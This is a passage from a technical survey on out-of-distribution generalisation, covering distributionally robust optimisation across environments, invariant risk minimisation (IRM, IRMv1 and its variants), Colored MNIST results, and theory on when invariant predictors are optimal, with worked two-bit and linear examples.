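*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same assumption to decisions instead of predictions. For example, a coffee retailer has to choose the initial stock of a new product. It has no sales figures for that product yet, but it has some for related products, each with its own distribution of demand. One layer of randomness determines a product's demand distribution, and the other determines its sales on a given day.

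Their method represents each product's distribution as a point in a function space. It fits a small ball around these points, leaving at most a share $\nu$ of them outside, and then adds a slack $s$ to the squared radius. It chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case expected cost over all distributions in the ball. This is distributionally robust optimisation as in the previous section, except that the differences between the observed environments help determine the ball.

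With a Gaussian kernel and $n$ observations from each of $N$ environments, the probability that a new environment lies outside the ball is at most

$$\nu+\frac{6}{s\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}+\frac{4}{s\sqrt n}.$$

This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data. Whenever the new environment lies inside the set over which the worst case is taken, the worst-case cost is an upper bound on the expected cost there. The bound applies to every possible decision at once, including the one the method selects.

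The bound is loose. Squared distances between the points cannot exceed 2, so a slack of 0.5 is large. At that slack, the second term alone is 1.2 with 100 environments, so the bound is useless. With 10,000 environments, 10,000 observations from each, $\nu=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound still allows a 31% chance of missing the new environment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be conservative, especially with few environments, and that they do not provide a practical rule for choosing $\nu$ and $s$. In their experiments on stock levels and investment portfolios, the method outperformed existing ones with a small or moderate number of environments, far fewer than the bound would require.

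### When the test environment is not another draw

Many applications have only a few training environments, which were not drawn at random. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) argues that domain generalisation methods often fail to beat ERM consistently because their guarantees rely on conditions such as having many or sufficiently diverse training environments. Such conditions cannot be verified with few environments.

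An example from Arjovsky's thesis shows how large the error can be. It is a version of the earlier example in which $X_1$ causes the label and the label causes $X_2$:

$$Y=X_1+\text{noise},\qquad X_2=\beta Y+\text{noise}.$$

The two noise terms and $X_1$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Only $\beta$ changes between environments. It is 10 in one training environment, 20 in the other, and −200 in the test environment.

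With unlimited data from a single environment, least squares gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(1+\beta^2)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\beta/(1+\beta^2)$. For $\beta=10$, these are $1/101$ and $10/101$. In the test environment, $X_2$ is about $-200Y$, so the prediction is about $-20Y$, and the mean squared error is 865. Predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ alone gives a mean squared error of 1 in every environment.

Adding the second training environment does not solve the problem:

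| Training method | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Error, $\beta=10$ | Error, $\beta=20$ | Error, $\beta=-200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, $\beta=10$ only | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 1.95 | 865 |
| Least squares, pooled | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.285 | 0.084 | 277 |
| Min-max over both | 0.204 | 0.060 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 332 |
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Min-max training reduces the largest error across the training environments from 0.285 to 0.204, as intended, but it does worse than pooling in the test environment.

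The reason is that min-max training is a form of reweighted ERM. Under technical conditions, it leads to a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training risks, because no small change to the predictor can reduce all the highest risks at once. For linear predictors and squared error, any such point is a minimum, so ERM with those environment weights gives the same predictor. Here the weights are 0.67 for $\beta=10$ and 0.33 for $\beta=20$. For any choice of environment weights, the coefficient on $X_2$ is between 0.050 and 0.099, and the test error is above 240.

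Arjovsky describes this as the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Reweighting interpolates, because it finds a compromise between the relations seen in training. For an environment between them, with $\beta=15$, the min-max predictor has an error of only 0.024. Its error is lower than that of $X_1$ alone for any $\beta$ from about 3.3 to 26.7, a range that extends somewhat beyond the training values but includes no negative values.

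These failures are consistent with the guarantees above. If $Q$ produces only the values 10 and 20, the guarantees cover new environments with those values, and −200 never occurs. If $Q$ also produces negative values, two draws are too few to reveal them. With a suitable $Q$ and enough draws, even pooling would work. For example, if $\beta$ is 10 or −10 with equal probability, the two relations cancel and least squares gives $X_2$ no weight.

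Arjovsky concludes that the case for ERM assumes too much by requiring the test environment to come from the same meta-distribution as the training environments, and too little by ignoring any structure that the environments share. In this example, the environments differ only in the number $\beta$.

A learner can detect this structure by comparing the training environments. When least squares uses both inputs, the best weight on $X_2$ is 0.099 in one environment and 0.050 in the other, whereas when it uses $X_1$ alone, the best weight is 1 in both. Extrapolation means discarding $X_2$ because its weight varies between environments, as invariant risk minimisation tries to do.

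## Invariant risk minimisation: a bilevel problem over representations

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares training environments in the same way, but uses features that the model learns from raw inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues start from the principle that a predictor should keep only the correlations whose strength stays the same across the training environments. In the cow example, the predictor should ignore the grass and use the animal's shape.

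### From causal variables to learned representations

The idea comes from **invariant causal prediction**, the method for finding causes that Peters and colleagues developed. It has three steps:

1. For every subset of the input variables, fit a regression of $Y$ on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass the test.
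3. Report only the variables that occur in every subset kept.

Suppose that the relation between $Y$ and its direct causes is the same in every environment, and that each test rejects an invariant subset with probability at most $\alpha$. Then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every reported variable is a direct cause. This is because the set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it passes, the third step reports only variables in that set.

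The method achieves this guarantee by being conservative, so it often returns no variables. In the previous section's example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $X_2=\beta Y+\text{noise}$, suppose that only $\beta$ differs between two environments. With enough data, the subset $\{X_1\}$ passes, while $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ fail. The empty subset also passes, because $Y$ has the same distribution in both environments, so no variable is in every passing subset. If the variance of $X_1$ differs too, the distribution of $Y$ changes, the empty subset fails, and the method returns $X_1$. With a single environment, the empty subset always passes, so the method identifies no causes.

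This procedure suits a table of meaningful variables, such as the activities of a few genes, but not photographs. No pixel causes the label "cow" by itself, and a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about $10^{236}$ subsets of pixels, too many to test one at a time. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use gradient descent to learn a representation, a function that turns the raw input into features.

IRM also requires less to stay the same across environments than invariant causal prediction does. In one of the paper's examples, the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction rejects even the correct subset $\{X_1\}$, because the errors have different distributions. IRM compares only the best predictions, and the best prediction from $X_1$ is the same in both environments.

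IRM always returns a predictor, but with no confidence guarantee that its features are causes. In simulations with 20 input variables and three training environments, Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM estimated the weights of the causal and non-causal variables more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction, which tended to reject most of the true causes.

### What counts as an invariant predictor

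Let $\Phi$ be a representation and $w$ a classifier that acts on its output, so that the whole predictor is $w\circ\Phi$. The representation **elicits an invariant predictor** across a set of environments if a single classifier is optimal in all of them at once:

$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every environment } e.$$

For squared loss and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best unrestricted classifier outputs the average label among all inputs with the same features. The definition is then equivalent to

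$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every pair of environments $e,e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. The features themselves may be more common in one environment than in another, as long as they mean the same thing for the label.

The two-bit example, with colour errors of 10% and 20% in the two training environments, is small enough to check every case.

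| Features kept | Average label, environment 1 | Average label, environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Digit bit $X_1$ | $0.5X_1$ | $0.5X_1$ | Yes |
| Colour bit $X_2$ | $0.8X_2$ | $0.6X_2$ | No |
| Whether the bits agree | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Both bits, when they agree | $0.93X_2$ | $0.85X_2$ | No |
| Both bits, when they disagree | $0.50X_2$ | $0.14X_2$ | No |

Of the 15 ways to merge the four possible inputs into groups, only three elicit an invariant predictor: keeping nothing, keeping the digit, and keeping only whether the bits agree. Of these three, only keeping the digit provides information about the label, so invariance alone does not make a predictor useful.

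Whether the colour counts as invariant also depends on the loss function. Under the zero-one loss, the best classifier on the colour bit depends only on which label is more likely. This makes "follow the colour" the best classifier in both training environments, so the colour would count as invariant. Under squared loss, the best outputs also reflect how reliable the colour is. They are 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, so the colour does not count as invariant.

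### The IRM problem

IRM looks for the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones:

$$\min_{(\Phi,w)\in\mathcal{I}}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi).$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of pairs that satisfy the invariance constraint, which means that $w$ is an optimal classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each training environment separately.

The outer problem is to choose a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$. Each training environment has its own inner problem, and the same $w$ must solve all of them. If different environments require different classifiers on top of $\Phi$, then $\Phi$ is not allowed, however low its training risk.

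In the two-bit example, with half the squared distance as the loss, the best predictor that uses only the digit has a loss of 0.375 in each environment, or 0.75 in total. The two uninformative representations each have a total loss of 1, so IRM selects the digit. ERM uses both bits and reaches a total of 0.44, but the invariance constraint excludes that solution, so IRM's total training loss is 0.31 higher.

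Unlike the general bilevel problem described earlier, IRM has no term for the test risk. Its objective and constraints depend only on the training environments, so one can estimate them from the available data.

Solving the problem therefore shows only that the predictor is invariant across the training environments. To conclude that its test risk is low, we must also assume that relations stable in training are stable everywhere in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. If the digit's error rate also changed in the test environment of the two-bit example, IRM would return the same digit predictor, and nothing in its objective would indicate the change. The next section covers when this assumption is justified.

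The constraint is useful only if the training environments differ. With one environment, or several identical ones, the best predictor overall already satisfies it, so IRM reduces to ERM.

### From IRM to IRMv1

The exact problem is hard to solve, because checking the constraint for each candidate representation means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived an approximation, **IRMv1**, that has a single level. They began by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

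$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,D(w,\Phi,e)\big].$$

Here $D$ measures how far $w$ is from being optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

**Squared distance as a penalty.** The squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for $e$ is an obvious choice for $D$, but it works badly. In the example with $\beta=10$, let the representation be $\Phi(x)=(x_1,\,c\,x_2)$, where $c$ scales the unstable input. The classifier $w=(1,0)$ predicts $Y$ by $X_1$ alone. The least-squares weights on the original inputs are 0.010 and 0.099, so the best classifier on the rescaled inputs is $(0.010,\ 0.099/c)$. Its squared distance from $w$ rises from 0.99 at $c=1$ to 1.96 at $c=0.1$ and 99 at $c=0.01$.

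At the correct solution, $c=0$, the unstable input is removed, $w$ is optimal, and the distance penalty is 0. But the penalty grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0, so gradient descent from any other starting point would increase $c$ instead of reducing it.

**A smooth penalty.** For squared loss, a linear classifier is optimal exactly when its errors are uncorrelated with every feature. One can measure the violation of this condition directly:

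$$D(w,\Phi,e)=\big\|\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\,(w\cdot\Phi(X^e)-Y^e)\big]\big\|^2.$$

In the example this equals $100c^2$, a smooth curve with its minimum at $c=0$.

**Fixing the classifier.** If we multiply every feature by 0.1 and every classifier weight by 10, the predictions stay the same but the new penalty falls by a factor of 100. Training could therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small without making the predictor any more invariant. Fixing $w$ prevents this. In principle, it doesn't limit which predictors we can learn, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. For example, a weight of 0.5 on the digit bit gives the same predictor as a weight of 1 on a feature that equals half the digit bit.

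The fixed classifier can be the single number 1, in which case $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself. Arjovsky and colleagues prove this for linear predictors and convex, differentiable risks. A linear predictor with weights $v$ is invariant, for some choice of representation and linear classifier, if and only if $v\cdot\nabla R^e(v)=0$ in every environment. This condition means that scaling the predictor's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 does not change the risk to first order in any environment.

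**The squared gradient.** The quantity $v\cdot\nabla R^e(v)$ is the derivative of the risk with respect to the fixed classifier, so its square can serve as the penalty for any differentiable loss and for nonlinear representations. This gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

During training, Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the penalty by multiplying the gradients from two separate small random batches from the same environment, which gives the right value on average. Squaring the gradient from one batch would overestimate the penalty, since noise in either direction adds to the square.

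### How the penalty behaves

In the two-bit example with half the squared loss, the derivative for a predictor $f$ is $\mathbb{E}[f^2]-\mathbb{E}[fY]$. The best predictor from colour alone on the pooled data is $0.7X_2$. Its derivative is −0.07 in the first environment, where larger outputs would reduce the loss, and +0.07 in the second, where smaller outputs would. The two derivatives cancel on the pooled data, but IRMv1 squares them before adding them, so they don't cancel in its penalty.

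Only two predictors of the form $aX_1+bX_2$ have a derivative of zero in both environments. One is $0.5X_1$, the best predictor that uses only the digit. The other always outputs 0, and its higher training risk rules it out. However, this second solution makes the problem non-convex, so gradient descent can give different results from different starting points.

With a finite $\lambda$, a model trained with IRMv1 still relies partly on colour. ERM gives colour a weight of 0.60. For large $\lambda$, the weight under IRMv1 is about $105/\lambda$, or 0.01 when $\lambda$ is 10,000. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) distinguishes penalties that eliminate an unstable feature at some finite strength from those that only shrink its influence. In this example, IRMv1 only shrinks the influence of colour.

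A stronger penalty can lower test accuracy. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) studies text classification in which actors' names are a shortcut to the label. Raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 100 reduced a measure of sensitivity to the names from 0.146 to 0.049 but also lowered out-of-distribution accuracy from 74.5% to 70.4%. For positive examples, the strongest penalty reversed the effect of the names instead of removing it.

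The penalty is also weaker than the original constraint. It detects whether rescaling all the outputs would reduce the risk in some environment, but not whether a nonlinear adjustment would. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a non-invariant predictor could have both low training risk and zero penalty. Kamath and colleagues later found two-bit environments where this happens, described in the next section.

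If the model is too simple, a strong penalty can also remove a stable input. Suppose $Y=X^2$ and $X$ is symmetric around zero. Then $X$ is the only cause of $Y$ and the relation never changes, but the only invariant predictor of the form $vX$ is zero, so the penalty removes $X$.

### The Colored MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, an image version of the two-bit example with the same error rates for digit and colour. They trained small neural networks ten times with each method. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across the runs.

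| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Ideal predictor that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 lost 17 points of training accuracy and gained 50 points in the test environment. Its test accuracy was within about six points of the greyscale network's, although nothing in its training specified which feature was unreliable.

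The network had not become fully invariant. A predictor that ignored colour would be about equally accurate everywhere, but IRMv1 was about four percentage points less accurate in the test environment than in training. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. The curves for the environments were much closer together than with ERM, but they still differed at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect that too few examples had such outputs to estimate the small differences between environments.

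The experiment favours IRM in one respect, because it is designed so that the digit's relation to the label is the same in all three environments. It is still a common test. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), for example, uses the same labels and colours but presents the training data as one sequence in which the colour's reliability changes halfway through.

Later studies that reran IRMv1 on this dataset obtained similar average accuracies, but sometimes with much more variation between runs. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) reports a test accuracy of 62.8% for IRMv1, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points across ten runs. Several groups have since looked for better ways to solve the IRM problem.

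### A game between environments

Ahuja and colleagues replaced the shared classifier with one classifier $w^e$ for each training environment, and averaged the classifiers' outputs to get the model's prediction. They treated the environments as players in a game. At each turn, training adjusts one environment's classifier to reduce the averaged model's risk in that environment, while the other classifiers stay fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, changing only one environment's classifier cannot reduce the risk in that environment.

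They prove that the averaged models at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Under this condition, changing a single $w^e$ can turn the average into any classifier in the class. At equilibrium, no such change reduces the risk in $e$, so the average is already optimal in every environment. The result also covers nonlinear classifiers, which IRMv1 does not, and the method has no penalty weight to choose.

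The two-bit example shows how the game can rule out the colour bit. If the classifiers may use only that bit, the best weight for the averaged model is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. Starting from zero, the first player moves to 1.6 and the second to −0.4, then the first to 2.0 and the second to −0.8. The average keeps alternating between 0.8 and 0.6, and there is no equilibrium. If the classifiers use the digit bit instead, the best weight is 0.5 in both environments, and the game ends after the first move.

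If the weights are bounded, the game can stop at a bound without reaching an invariant predictor. With weights restricted to between −10 and 10, the colour game ends with weights of 10 and −8.8. Their average, 0.6, is optimal only in the second environment.

Ahuja and colleagues observed such oscillations in their experiments. On Colored Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing coloured in the same way as the digits, training accuracy swung between 88% and 75%. When accuracy was low, the model's output was almost uncorrelated with colour, so they stopped training there. They chose the accuracy threshold for stopping by looking at the training curve.

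They tested one version of the game with a fixed representation and one that also learned the representation. On Colored Fashion MNIST, these reached test accuracies of 69.3% and 70.2%, against 55.3% for IRMv1. On the three other datasets, IRMv1's mean accuracy was about two to three points higher than that of the better version. On Colored MNIST, the version that learned the representation reached only 49.1%, almost 14 points less than IRMv1. The main gain was consistency, as the game's results varied less between runs than IRMv1's on all four datasets. On Colored MNIST, for example, the standard deviation was 9.6 points for IRMv1 and 2.7 for the game with the fixed representation.

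### Keeping the two levels

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, object that the game produces an ensemble of classifiers, whereas IRM requires a single classifier for all environments. Their bilevel method, BLOC-IRM, fits a separate classifier for each environment at the inner level and averages their weights into one. The outer level adjusts the representation to reduce the training risk of the averaged classifier, plus a penalty on the squared gradient of its risk in each environment. The penalty is needed because an average of classifiers, each optimal in its own environment, may not be optimal in any of them.

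The inner problems are independent of one another and unconstrained, so it is easy to calculate how the averaged classifier changes with the representation. In practice, Zhang and colleagues take a single gradient step for each environment, as in the meta-learning methods described earlier, instead of solving the inner problem fully.

They also found that earlier results were weak partly because of the training procedure. Most studies had followed the original experiment in using all 50,000 training images at every step. With batches of about 1,000 images, the average accuracy of IRMv1 on Colored MNIST rose from 67.1% to 68.3%, and all six other methods they tested also improved.

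These accuracies are averages over 19 test environments, with colour error rates from 5% to 95%. A single test environment can be misleading. The game method did better than IRMv1 at the usual error rate of 90%, but worse at rates below 40%.

BLOC-IRM had the highest average accuracy on each of the five other datasets in the main comparison, although its gains over IRMv1 were modest. On two artificial datasets with a strong shortcut, it beat IRMv1 by 1.6 and 2.2 points, and ERM by more than 20. On three collections of ordinary photographs or drawings, it beat IRMv1 by 0.9 to 1.4 points and ERM by 0.4 to 1.0.

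### Learning the penalty weight

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead used a second neural network to calculate $\lambda$ from the current parameters of the representation. Training adjusts this network to increase the penalty, and adjusts the representation to reduce the sum of risk and penalty. They treat $\lambda$ as a Lagrange multiplier, a variable that weights violations of a constraint. One version of the method also replaces the squared gradient with a penalty based on the gradient's absolute value.

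The table compares both versions with ordinary IRM on two classification tasks. The first uses simulated data in which the strength of a shortcut changes over time. The second is to recognise smiles, which correlate with gender, in celebrity photographs.

| Method | Simulated data, worst test environment | Celebrity photographs, mean |
|---|---|---|
| IRM with fixed $\lambda$ | 85.6% | 76.3% |
| Learned $\lambda$, squared gradient | 88.3% | 77.9% |
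| Learned $\lambda$, absolute gradient | 88.8% | 79.5% |

Learning $\lambda$ also helped on data about land cover, incomes and house prices, but the theory does not explain why the learned values should be good. The penalty is never negative, so the second network can always increase its objective by making $\lambda$ larger, and only limits on its parameters or the length of training prevent $\lambda$ from growing indefinitely. The convergence theorem uses steps of length $1/k^p$ with $p>1$, whose total length is finite, so the parameters must converge whether or not they are near a solution.

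### Extrapolating the penalty

IRMv1 penalises reliance on a spurious feature only weakly when the training environments are similar. With colour errors of 10% and 20%, the predictor $0.7X_2$ has a penalty of 0.0049 in each environment. With errors of 14% and 16%, the penalty is 25 times smaller, although the colour may be just as unreliable in other environments.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if a predictor's total training risk is at most $\delta$, its squared gradient in each training environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change. A large network that uses a shortcut to fit the training data almost perfectly therefore has a small penalty.

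One remedy is to calculate the penalty for imagined environments that differ more than the real ones. Each training environment gets a weight, which may be negative down to a set limit, and the weights must add up to 1. The method uses the weights that make the total penalty largest. For two environments and a lower limit of −1, the weights are 2 for the environment with the larger penalty and −1 for the other, so any difference between the two counts for more. A second version instead adds the variance of the penalties across environments.

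Yoshida and Slavakis square the gradient for each example before averaging, so that these weighted sums correspond to mixtures of distributions. The resulting penalty is never smaller than the original, but it also depends on label noise. For the digit predictor $0.5X_1$, which is invariant, the new penalty is about 0.19 in both environments instead of zero.

In simulations with two training environments, the version with negative weights reduced the error in the estimated causal weights by 29% to 72% compared with IRMv1. The reduction was smallest when the environments were most alike. On images, the variance version did better, raising accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1% and the average over four datasets from 68.2% to 69.3%. ERM averaged only 48.4% because it reached about 30% on the two coloured datasets.

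The other two datasets were PACS, which has pictures in four styles, and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. Zhang and colleagues had also used both, with the same type of network.

| Study | Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PACS | 70.0% | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Yoshida and Slavakis | PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | VLCS | 63.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
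| Yoshida and Slavakis | VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% | 51.2% |

The studies differ in their training and evaluation procedures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Of the three methods, BLOC-IRM performed best in the paper that introduced it and worst in the experiments by Yoshida and Slavakis. Their variance version of IRMv1 reached 75.9% on PACS and 58.4% on VLCS, within one percentage point of ERM on both.

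## When the invariant solution minimises out-of-distribution risk, and when it fails

Because IRM uses only training risks, the argument that its solution will do well in new environments depends on four claims:

1. Some informative representation is invariant across the whole environment set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.
2. Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.
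3. Training finds the best predictor that uses such a representation.
4. That predictor has the lowest maximum risk over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.

The first claim is an assumption about the world. The theorems and counterexamples below mostly concern the other three.

### Why a stable feature can be the safest choice

*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves the fourth claim for a very wide set of environments. The input is divided into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The set contains every distribution in which the label $Y$ has one fixed relation to $X_1$, while $X_2$ may be related to $Y$ in any way. Under squared loss, predicting the average label given $X_1$ minimises the maximum risk over this set.

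This holds because, for every environment $a$, the set also contains an environment $b$ in which $X_1$ and $Y$ are distributed as in $a$, but $X_2$ is independent of both. In $b$, no predictor can do better than the stable predictor, which outputs the average label given $X_1$. The stable predictor ignores $X_2$, so its risk is the same in $a$ and $b$. Every predictor's worst-case risk is therefore at least as high as the stable predictor's. In the two-bit example, $b$ is an environment where the colour is wrong half the time. No predictor has a loss below 0.375 there, and the digit predictor has a loss of 0.375 in every environment.

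Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a more general version. An invariant feature is enough if, for every environment, the set also contains a modified environment in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label. They call this the controllability condition. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the modified environment could be a studio with the same wind and light but an empty background.

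The example also shows that the environment set can be too small or too large. If it contains only animals in their natural habitats, the background always adds information about the label, so a predictor that ignores the background is not optimal. If it includes complete darkness, the animal's appearance no longer has the same relation to the label across environments, so the appearance is not invariant.

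Even an invariant predictor can be the wrong one if there are several to choose from. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two inputs that take the values −1, 0 and 1, and a label of +1 or −1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given the first input and $0.3X_2$ given the second. Using both inputs together is not invariant, so IRM has to choose one. With a parameter $\theta$ between −1/6 and 1/3 that describes the environment, the losses are

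$$R^e(0.3X_1)=0.47,\qquad R^e(0.3X_2)=0.47+0.09\,\theta.$$

If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects $X_2$. But as $\theta$ approaches 1/3, $X_2$ is almost always 0 and the loss approaches 0.5, no better than always predicting zero. $X_2$ becomes uninformative even though its relation to the label never changes. Koyama and Yamaguchi's theorem about selecting the most informative invariant feature excludes this case, because it requires all invariant features to be functions of a single one.

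### Conditions under which every IRM solution is optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu prove that, for squared loss and their wide set of environments, every solution of the IRM problem minimises the maximum risk if four conditions hold.

| Condition | Purpose | Can training data confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every continuous representation that is invariant in training is invariant across $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ | Excludes features that only appear stable | No, because it concerns unseen environments |
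| The training environments together cover all possible values of $X_1$ | Determines the predictor wherever someone might use it | No, because the learner does not know $X_1$ or its full range |
| The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$ | Lets the representation preserve $X_1$ | Not exactly, but the builder can choose a large number |
| $Y$ given $X_1$ has a continuous probability density | Ensures that a continuous function can be the best predictor | No, but it is a mild assumption |

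The result follows mainly from the first condition, which rules out representations that depend on $X_2$ as well as $X_1$. For any such representation, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains one environment where a certain value of the representation always occurs with labels in some range, and another where that value never does. The representation is therefore not invariant across $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, and by the first condition it cannot be invariant across the training environments either. This leaves only functions of $X_1$, from which IRM selects the best.

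Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody knows which training environments would satisfy this condition in their general setting. Their theorem also assumes that IRM is solved exactly, with unlimited data, and does not cover IRMv1. For cross-entropy loss, they replace the density condition with the requirement that no value of $X_1$ determines the label with certainty. The cow example violates this requirement if shape always identifies the animal.

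Covering the values of $X_1$ in training matters more in classification than in regression. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that in linear classification, no guarantee is possible unless the stable features' values in new environments also occur in training. In linear regression, guarantees are possible without this overlap. Numerical labels can be used to find the slope of a line and extend it beyond the training data, but in classification, several boundaries may separate the training classes perfectly and still assign different classes to points elsewhere.

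### How many environments reveal the invariance

For linear models, the number of training environments decides whether invariance in training carries over. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the label is a linear function of hidden stable variables plus noise. The $d$ observed inputs are linear mixtures of these variables and others, whose relation to the noise may vary between environments. Suppose a linear representation of rank $r$, which keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs, elicits an invariant predictor in training. That predictor is then invariant everywhere if there are more than

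$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

training environments in "linear general position". This means roughly that each environment adds a constraint that the others do not already imply, and almost all sets of environments satisfy it.

With 20 inputs and a rank of 10, the theorem requires 13 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic, and IRM did well with only three environments in their 20-input simulations.

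*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) objects that the theorem does not link the rank to IRM's objective, so it gives no guarantee for the solution that IRM selects. The theorem also doesn't show what happens with fewer environments. The paper studies a model in which the label is +1 or −1 and the hidden features are Gaussian, with means that depend on the label. The means of the stable features are the same in every environment, while those of the $d_e$ "environmental" features vary. If the input is a linear function of the stable and environmental features, then apart from degenerate cases, the IRM solution is the best predictor that uses only the stable features exactly when the number of environments exceeds $d_e$.

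A small example shows why. Let both labels be equally likely. There is one stable feature with mean $Y$, and there are two environmental features, $U$ and $V$. Given the label, all three features are independent and have variance 1. The means of $(U,V)$ are $(2Y,0)$ in the first training environment, $(0,2Y)$ in the second and $(-Y,-Y)$ in the test environment. Neither $U$ nor $V$ is invariant, but $(U+V)/\sqrt2$ has mean $\sqrt2\,Y$ and variance 1 in both training environments.

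| Features used | Error in each training environment | Error in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| $(U+V)/\sqrt2$ | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Both | 4.2% | 71.8% |

IRM selects the last row, which satisfies its constraint and has the lowest training risk. The combination would violate the constraint in a third training environment where $(U,V)$ has mean $(Y,0)$. In general, a misleading combination must satisfy one equation per environment and has $d_e$ adjustable weights, so one usually exists until there are more environments than environmental features. It can even have lower training risk than the stable features while using none of them, as in the second row.

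For the two-bit example with a fixed digit error and a colour error that can take any value, Kamath and colleagues prove that any two environments with different colour errors are enough to identify all the invariant predictors. Two are enough here because the four possible inputs can be merged in only 15 ways, whereas the Gaussian features can be combined in infinitely many.

Kamath and colleagues extend this result to any finite set of inputs and labels, provided that the environments depend analytically on some parameters. An analytic function is one whose values on any small stretch determine it everywhere. Almost any two environments are then enough for full IRM, but they may not be if the dependence is only continuous. In their counterexample, the digit is wrong 10% of the time while the colour's error rises from 0 to 30%, and after that the colour's error stays fixed while the digit's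 rises. Someone who trains on every environment from the first phase will conclude that the digit is stable, and cannot tell from the training data whether this will change.

### How the linear relaxation fails on two-bit environments

IRMv1 may miss the invariant predictors even when two environments are enough to identify them, because its penalty is weaker than the full constraint. Kamath and colleagues study the limit of an infinitely strong penalty, where the derivative of the risk with respect to the scale of the outputs must be zero in every training environment. They call this problem a linear relaxation of IRM because it allows every predictor that IRM allows and possibly others.

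In their example, the digit is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. The table gives each method's predictor, in the form $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, and its loss, which is half the squared error.

| Method | Digit weight $w_1$ | Colour weight $w_2$ | Loss, training 1 | Loss, training 2 | Loss, test |
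|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the outputs they list for its predictor give 0.30. The relaxation relies on colour more than ERM does, although the digit is more predictive than colour in both training environments.

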